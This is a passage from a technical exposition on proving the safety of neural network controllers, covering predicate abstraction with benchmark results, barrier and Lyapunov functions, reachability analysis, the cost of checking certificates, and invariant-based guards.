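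Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated this choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their tool starts with no predicates and looks for a path through the groups that ends in an unsafe one. It then tries to follow the path with actual states. If the environment does not allow one of the steps, the tool adds predicates that rule out the path. Software verifiers often take such predicates from interpolants, but this tool calculates them by working backwards from the failed step.

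A path can also fail because the network selects a different action from the one the path requires. The tool then compares the state where the path failed with another state in the same group where the network selects the required action, and adds bounds on individual variables that separate the two states. These bounds only approximate the network's decision boundary, and Vinzent and colleagues leave more precise descriptions to future work.

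They tested the tool on planning problems, using networks with two hidden layers. In the block-stacking problems, a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain positions of the sliding tiles are unsafe. The table gives the running times for policies trained without regard to the cost of moves, with the number of predicates in brackets.

| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
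|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 9 s (19) | 13 s (20) | 82 s (20) |
| 6 blocks | 255 s (40) | 281 s (38) | 5,934 s (34) |
| 8 blocks | 29,156 s (64) | not finished in 12 hours | not finished in 12 hours |
| 8-puzzle | policy was unsafe | 39,868 s (123) | 42,286 s (128) |

Of the 27 policies, the tool proved 14 safe and found unsafe runs for six. The general model checker nuXmv proved none of the 27 safe with any of the methods tested. One of these methods, IC3, builds an invariant gradually by excluding states that could lead to unsafe ones. It did not finish on any policy. On three of the six unsafe policies, however, at least one nuXmv method found an unsafe run faster than the new tool.

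The comparison did not include McMillan's procedure. Kolárik and colleagues also searched for inductive invariants, but their steps were the layers of a single network rather than successive moments in a run.

Each predicate is easy to read, since most are bounds on one variable or comparisons of a few variables. The complete invariant may be harder to read because it can combine up to 128 predicates in many ways. A checker could still verify it one step at a time, as the tool does during its search.

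### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Control engineers often describe the invariant with a function. A barrier function V assigns a number to each state so that V ≤ 0 in every starting state, V > 0 in every unsafe state, and no step leads from V ≤ 0 to V > 0. The condition V ≤ 0 is then an inductive invariant. For the one-dimensional controller, V(x) = x − 1 gives the invariant x ≤ 1, which is the same as the one from the interpolation procedure.

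A Lyapunov function V is mainly used to prove stability. It is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at each step. If V falls throughout the region V ≤ c, the system cannot leave that region. The region is then an inductive invariant if it contains the starting states and no unsafe ones.

The one-dimensional controller has no Lyapunov function that covers negative states, because x = −1 leads to −1.2, then −1.44, and so on. The invariant x ≤ 1 includes these states because only large values of x are unsafe. Real runs stay between 0 and 1, but the interpolant omits the lower limit because the refutation did not need it. An engineer can see from x ≤ 1 that the certificate does not rule out x falling without limit, and can add a requirement if that matters.

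Barrier functions are especially useful when the state changes continuously, because we don't have to calculate where the system will be later. Suppose the controller also reacts continuously and the state changes at the rate dx/dt = 0.2x + u. To check V(x) = x − 1, we only need the rate at x = 1, which is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. This is negative, so x cannot rise past 1.

Interpolation needs a formula for each step. For a continuous system, finding one usually requires solving a differential equation, and the solution may contain exponentials or have no exact formula. We can over-approximate each step instead, but the approximation errors may make the proof fail. Another problem is that a digital controller typically acts at intervals while the car or robot keeps moving, so an invariant that covers only the moments of decision does not rule out a collision between those moments.

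For continuous systems, reachability tools instead calculate a region that contains every state the system can reach within a given time. According to EasyChair's *ARCH25* (2025), five such tools took part in that year's friendly competition for neural controllers, which had 12 benchmarks. Marzari and colleagues point out that the errors of one such method grow with the length of the run. The one-dimensional controller shows the same problem in discrete time. If a tool bounds x and u separately, it can use only u ≤ 0, so its upper limits for x are 1.2, 1.44, 1.728 and 2.07. It raises a false alarm after four steps, although the real upper limit falls at every step.

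### Which certificate is easier to check and read?

Interpolation and barrier functions can lead to the same invariant, which then takes the same effort to check. That effort depends mainly on the invariant's form. A single inequality such as x ≤ 1 adds almost nothing to the formula for one step. An "or" of thousands of inequalities, like the interpolants from the trials on trained classifiers, would give the solver many more cases before and after the step.

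Polynomial barriers allow the same kind of check as nonlinear interpolants, with sums of squares as multipliers. But the check requires replacing the network with polynomial constraints first, and a polynomial in many variables is hard to read.

Engineers can also train a second network to serve as the barrier or Lyapunov function. Training can penalise violations of the step condition directly, whereas an ordinary interpolation algorithm is not designed to produce an inductive result. But the trained function may still violate the conditions somewhere, so it needs its own proof. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". For a system that moves in steps, the formula to be proved contains the controller and two copies of the barrier network, one for the current state and one for the next. A reader can learn very little from the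 barrier network's weights, although a program can plot the region the network defines if the state has only two variables.

Such proofs seem manageable for small systems, because in experiments by Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, minimized proofs about control-system certificates took only seconds to check.

All these certificates depend on the formula for the environment, which may be inaccurate. If an unpredictable disturbance can raise the next state by up to 0.3, the invariant x ≤ 1 still holds, because 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The wider invariant x ≤ 1.5 tolerates a disturbance of up to 0.45, but x ≤ 1.76 tolerates only 0.008, because it extends almost to the point where the controller loses control. An engineer can calculate these margins and choose the invariant that tolerates the largest error.

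An invariant can also supply the guard that a moving system needs. In the original system without disturbances, a guard could calculate 1.2x + u before each action and replace u with −0.2 if the result is above 1. From any state with x ≤ 1, the replacement gives 1.2x − 0.2 ≤ 1, so the invariant holds whatever the learned controller outputs. With disturbances of up to 0.3, the guard would have to replace u with −0.5 whenever the result is above 0.7. The proof doesn't require a formula for the network, but someone still has to find an invariant and a replacement action that works everywhere inside it. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated such guards mainly in small, finite-state systems.
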